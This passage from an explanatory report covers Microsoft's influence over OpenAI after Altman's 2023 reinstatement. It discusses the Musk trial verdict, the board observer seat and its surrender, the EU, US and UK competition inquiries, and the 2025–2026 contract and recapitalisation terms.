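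In his defence, Nadella said the board could ignore him, but no director was on the thread, and the directors may not have known which of Altman's preferences had come from Microsoft. Altman could have made an objection from Nadella a condition of his return, and the directors would then have had to accept it or risk losing the staff. No published message shows that he did this.

Microsoft had no power to block a director, but Altman wanted its consent and would probably have avoided anyone whom Nadella firmly opposed. Smith objected to Summers, but Nadella never said that Microsoft could not accept him, so there is no way to know whether a refusal would have kept Summers off the board.

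### What the Musk trial decided

These messages became public through Musk's lawsuit, which did not settle what they meant. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves and breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated assets for a charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026.

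On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, and The American Bazaar reports that OpenAI's lawyers sought to show that any harm occurred before 2021. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

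The jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim along with the others, so Microsoft won the case without any ruling on whether its conduct in November 2023 was proper. Microsoft worded its own statement carefully on this point, welcoming the decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

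The trial was also poorly suited to testing Nadella's view that safety had not been the problem. Law360 reports that Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety or arguing about it at length, and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions on the subject. She said a trial about harm from AI might come one day, but this one was about an alleged breach of charitable trust.

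Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports only that he announced an appeal, although its headline suggests he had already filed one. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. If Musk won on that point, the claim against Microsoft could return to court, but a judge or jury would still have to decide it.

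## The observer seat, the antitrust inquiries and the rights Microsoft kept

On 29 November 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced Altman's return, he and the new chair, Bret Taylor, told staff that the nonprofit board would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft. OpenAI published their messages the same day. Microsoft gave up the seat a little over seven months later, while competition authorities in the EU, the UK and the US were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

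### What the seat allowed

The observer could attend board meetings and see confidential information but could not vote, including on the choice of directors, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting observer position on OpenAI board* (2023). Microsoft gave the role to Dee Templeton, a vice president with more than 25 years at the company. She reported to Kevin Scott and led the team that managed Microsoft's work with OpenAI. She had begun attending meetings by early January 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Picks Dee Templeton as OpenAI Board Observer* (2024). Her job prepared her to follow the discussions, but her appointment also let one of the people managing Microsoft's side of the partnership read OpenAI's board papers.

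The seat only partly met Nadella's demand for no more surprises. Templeton would hear about plans discussed at ordinary board meetings, such as a new product or a change in structure, but not necessarily about a plan to dismiss the chief executive. The four directors who dismissed Altman had left out Brockman, their own chair, and could have left out an observer too. Neither Altman nor Taylor mentioned any right for Microsoft to be notified of a decision or consulted first.

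### Whether Microsoft asked for it

GeekWire reported that Nadella had said publicly that Microsoft did not want a board seat, but other reports suggest that it did. On 22 November, a week before the announcement, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) cited sources of The Verge who said that Altman and Microsoft both wanted seats on the enlarged board. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* reports that Microsoft "pushed for the spot" after Altman's dismissal. Microsoft later wrote that it had "accepted" the role, which suggests that OpenAI offered it.

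The Verge's sources were anonymous and Axios cites none, but Microsoft did get an observer seat soon afterwards. The accounts are compatible, because Nadella could have wanted access to the board without wanting a director on it. Unlike a director, an observer has no vote and no legal duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft had never used its earlier right to appoint a director. It probably wanted the information that came with a seat more than the vote.

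### Why an observer matters in competition law

Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors as well as partners. Both developed AI models and sold chatbots, and Microsoft told the CMA that ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI announced in August 2023, directly targeted Microsoft's existing business customers. An observer from Microsoft could learn about OpenAI's prices, its unreleased products or its talks with other cloud companies.

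*It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings* (Meyer, 2024) includes a letter about a risk other than misuse of that information. Its writer, a retired chair of a listed company, doubted that directors could have candid discussions with major customers or large shareholders in the room, but saw no problem with inviting customers to discuss a particular topic for a limited time.

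US law restricts shared directors more clearly than it restricts observers. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute, generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. An observer is neither, so the seat carried less legal risk than a directorship while still giving access to many of the same discussions. Microsoft and OpenAI had previously shared a director, Reid Hoffman, for over three years according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission.

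Merger authorities may also treat board representation as evidence that an investor can direct a company's policy. A seat without a vote could not show this by itself, but it could strengthen a case already based on Microsoft's money, computing power and contracts.

### The letter of 9 July 2024

Microsoft gave up its observer seat, effective immediately, in a letter to OpenAI on 9 July 2024. It wrote that it had taken the role while OpenAI was rebuilding its board, and that the role had "provided insights into the board's activities without compromising its independence". Microsoft said it had since seen "significant progress" from the new board and no longer thought the role necessary. Axios notes that Microsoft was "confirming" its decision, so the two companies had probably discussed it already.

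The board's growth gives this explanation some support. The board had gone from three directors to eight since November, adding Altman and four new independent members, so Microsoft had less reason to fear that a few inexperienced people would cause another crisis. But this explains only why Microsoft could leave, not why a company that had spent $13 billion and had complained about being kept uninformed would give up a free source of information.

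Most outside commentators pointed to antitrust pressure to explain why Microsoft gave up its observer seat. Chan (2024), in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*, quotes Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer at the UK firm Fladgate, who said it was "not hard to conclude" that regulators' interest had heavily influenced the decision. Haffner inferred this from the timing and did not claim to know Microsoft's reasons.

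According to a footnote in the CMA's decision, Microsoft sent the UK authority a submission on 8 July, the day before the letter, arguing that events since November 2023, including OpenAI's partnership with Apple, showed that OpenAI was independent. Having an observer on OpenAI's board made that argument harder to make. This strengthens the inference that Microsoft gave up the seat because of antitrust pressure, though no published document shows that it did. Antitrust pressure explains the timing better than the board's progress does, but both could have contributed.

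The decision also affected Apple, which had announced in June that iPhone and Mac users would be able to send questions to ChatGPT through Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple executive Phil Schiller would get an observer seat, which would have let two competitors observe the same board. Bass (2024), in *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI amid increasing regulatory scrutiny*, reports that Apple dropped the plan, while an OpenAI spokesperson said the company would have no observers after Microsoft left. It is unclear whether Apple chose to withdraw or had to because of OpenAI's new policy.

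Chan reports that OpenAI replaced the seats with regular meetings for its investors and largest partners, including Microsoft and Apple. OpenAI said the meetings would cover progress on its mission and improve collaboration on safety and security. They gave Microsoft less protection against surprises than an observer seat, because an observer hears directors debate before they decide, while OpenAI chooses what to share at a stakeholder meeting.

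Microsoft may have had other ways to stay informed. FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships they studied gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the cloud company's executives advise the AI developer. They did not say whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI included either arrangement.

### The EU and US inquiries

By July 2024 the European Commission had concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, so the partnership fell outside EU merger rules, which apply only if one company gains a controlling influence over another. The Commission had turned to antitrust rules on abuse of a dominant position and asked Microsoft and OpenAI whether "certain exclusivity clauses" could harm competitors, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

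Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed the merger finding that September. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, Vestager (2024) said officials had been examining control even before Altman's dismissal and Microsoft's observer seat. She added that the Commission would keep monitoring the relationship, but did not report the outcome of its questions about exclusivity. The Commission reached its merger finding while Microsoft still held the seat, so the seat had not been enough to establish control under EU law.

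In the US, the FTC had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet and Anthropic in January 2024 to provide information about their partnerships. According to Bass, US authorities had opened separate investigations into Microsoft's position in AI and its deal with Inflection, another AI company. Because of how they had structured their deals, none of the companies in the FTC's study had notified US antitrust agencies in advance, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reports.

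In findings published in January 2025, the FTC's staff discussed the observer seat as an example of how a cloud company might influence an AI developer, and noted that Microsoft would still receive information at the stakeholder meetings. They also found that cloud companies had obtained sensitive information through the partnership contracts. One company saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner, and at least one partnership let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams. The staff removed names from much of this evidence, so it shows what such partnerships can involve but not necessarily what Microsoft received.

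Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, said the report showed how these partnerships could lock in AI start-ups and expose information in ways that undermined fair competition. But the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the study could not force Microsoft or OpenAI to change their contracts.

### The UK decision

The CMA examined Microsoft's part in Altman's return more closely than the other two authorities did in their published findings. It asked for comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023, less than three weeks after his reinstatement, because it thought Microsoft might have gained more control over OpenAI. It then gathered evidence for 15 months before opening a formal inquiry. The CMA's case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), lists 4 March 2025 as the start of that inquiry and 5 March as the date of the decision. The CMA published the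 full text of the decision on 15 April.

UK merger law recognises three levels of control:

- Material influence is the ability to influence a company's policy materially.
- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy in practice.
- A controlling interest is legal control, usually through a majority of votes.

The CMA can review a deal when an investor first reaches one of these levels or moves up to a higher one. It found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, but it was years too late to review that step. It had not investigated in 2019 because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. It could now consider only whether Microsoft had moved up to de facto control.

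Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This was a safe concession, because a change to this lower level of control in 2019 fell outside the time limit. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even this much influence. In September 2024 it changed its position and told the CMA that Microsoft had a hold over five "critical inputs", giving examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. The published text does not name the inputs. OpenAI was by then planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's consent, so it stood to gain if a regulator reduced Microsoft's power.

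The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. It accepted that Altman might not have been reinstated without Microsoft's active support, including the offer to hire OpenAI's staff. But Microsoft had not acted alone, because OpenAI's executives and employees had organised the petition and threatened to resign. Microsoft also had very little direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and other senior staff.

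The CMA knew that Altman had consulted Microsoft about the new board, but found that Microsoft's role "was not decisive". It redacted the next passage, so readers cannot check all of its reasoning. The text messages released in 2026 are broadly consistent with this finding, since Microsoft's executives got few of the directors they wanted.

The distinction between an influential actor and a driver makes sense under the legal test, since de facto control would have required the ability to determine OpenAI's commercial policy in general. Microsoft's part could still have been significant, because its support could have been necessary for Altman's return even if it couldn't bring that about alone.

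Giving up the observer seat counted slightly in Microsoft's favour. The CMA cited it as a sign that Microsoft's influence had limits, along with the board's growth to ten members by January 2025 and OpenAI's success in raising money elsewhere. In October 2024 OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion, partly from Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks. The CMA based its overall conclusion on OpenAI's new sources of computing power, new investors and deals with other companies, and did not mention the seat again.

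Computing power was particularly important. Until January 2025, Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier, apart from some exceptions it had granted. The companies then agreed that Microsoft would have the first right to supply new capacity, but that OpenAI could buy it elsewhere if Microsoft did not provide enough. *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the UK law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the CMA's investigation. If so, the investigation may have reduced Microsoft's influence even though the CMA closed it without ordering anything.

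Critics thought the CMA had given in to political pressure. According to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a digital rights group, pointed out that the decision came within weeks of the government installing Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, as interim chair. The government had removed the previous chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response to its call for ideas to increase economic growth. Curling said big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

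The timing gives her argument some support, but the CMA had reached similar conclusions about other AI partnerships in 2024, when Bokkerink was still chair. Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, said the case had taken so long because the relationship kept changing. He also warned against reading the result as a "clean bill of health". The CMA had decided that it could not review the partnership under merger law, so it never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition.

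### Microsoft's consent to the recapitalisation

Microsoft's approval rights, which dated from its first investment, gave it more power over OpenAI's restructuring than an observer could have had. In December 2024, OpenAI announced plans to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, described Microsoft's formal position on the board as "zero voting rights," but he confirmed in a deposition that the conversion needed Microsoft's approval.

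OpenAI had complained about this to the CMA in October 2024. According to a partly redacted footnote in the decision, OpenAI claimed that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA replied that the right in question was a normal protection for a financial investor, but that the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

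GeekWire reports that OpenAI also had to complete the recapitalisation by the end of 2025 to receive financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Microsoft could therefore delay both the restructuring and the financing. It had reason not to push too hard, since it would lose as an investor and a supplier if OpenAI ran short of funds. Even so, the negotiations took nearly a year and strained the relationship, according to Fortune (2025).

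The companies had to agree how many shares Microsoft would get in place of its capped claim on profits. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. A low figure favoured Microsoft because a claim with a fixed maximum is worth a larger share of a less valuable company. FTC staff cited a reported cap of $92 billion, which would equal about 52 per cent of a company worth $177 billion but only 26 per cent of one worth $353 billion. (This is a rough guide, since Microsoft might never have received the full amount.)

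In September 2025 the companies agreed on a 32.5 per cent stake in OpenAI for Microsoft, but SoftBank's investment diluted everyone's holdings and reduced it to about 27 per cent. The deal closed on 28 October and implied a valuation of $500 billion for OpenAI, which made Microsoft's shares worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested.

Microsoft also made its access to OpenAI's technology more secure. An independent panel, rather than the nonprofit board, now decides whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032 either way. Microsoft therefore has less reason to care who sits on the board, because the directors can no longer cut off its access to later models by declaring AGI.

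### After the 2026 contract changes

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company. The main terms have changed as follows:

| | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Capped share of profits | About 27% of shares | Still a major shareholder |
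| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with an exception for AGI | Runs until 2032, even if OpenAI achieves AGI | Runs until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Cloud computing | Exclusive supplier | No right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to $250 billion of Azure services | Primary partner; OpenAI may use any cloud to serve customers |

Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a revenue share until 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total limit, regardless of its technological progress. Investors seem to have seen the new terms as a modest loss for Microsoft. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that Microsoft's shares fell about 3 per cent, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly.

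Neither the list of terms OpenAI published in April 2026 nor GeekWire's account of the 2025 deal mentions a right for Microsoft to nominate directors or send a board observer. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns only a minority of the public benefit corporation's shares, but according to OpenAI, the foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. A confidential contract could entitle Microsoft to advance notice of major decisions, but the companies have not announced one.

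The new terms made Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's board for technology, but the board's decisions can still affect the value of Microsoft's stake in the company. In June 2026 OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, filed confidential paperwork for a possible stock market listing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). If Microsoft still held 27 per cent, its stake was worth about $230 billion at that valuation. Another sudden dismissal of the chief executive could reduce that value even if Microsoft kept full access to OpenAI's models.
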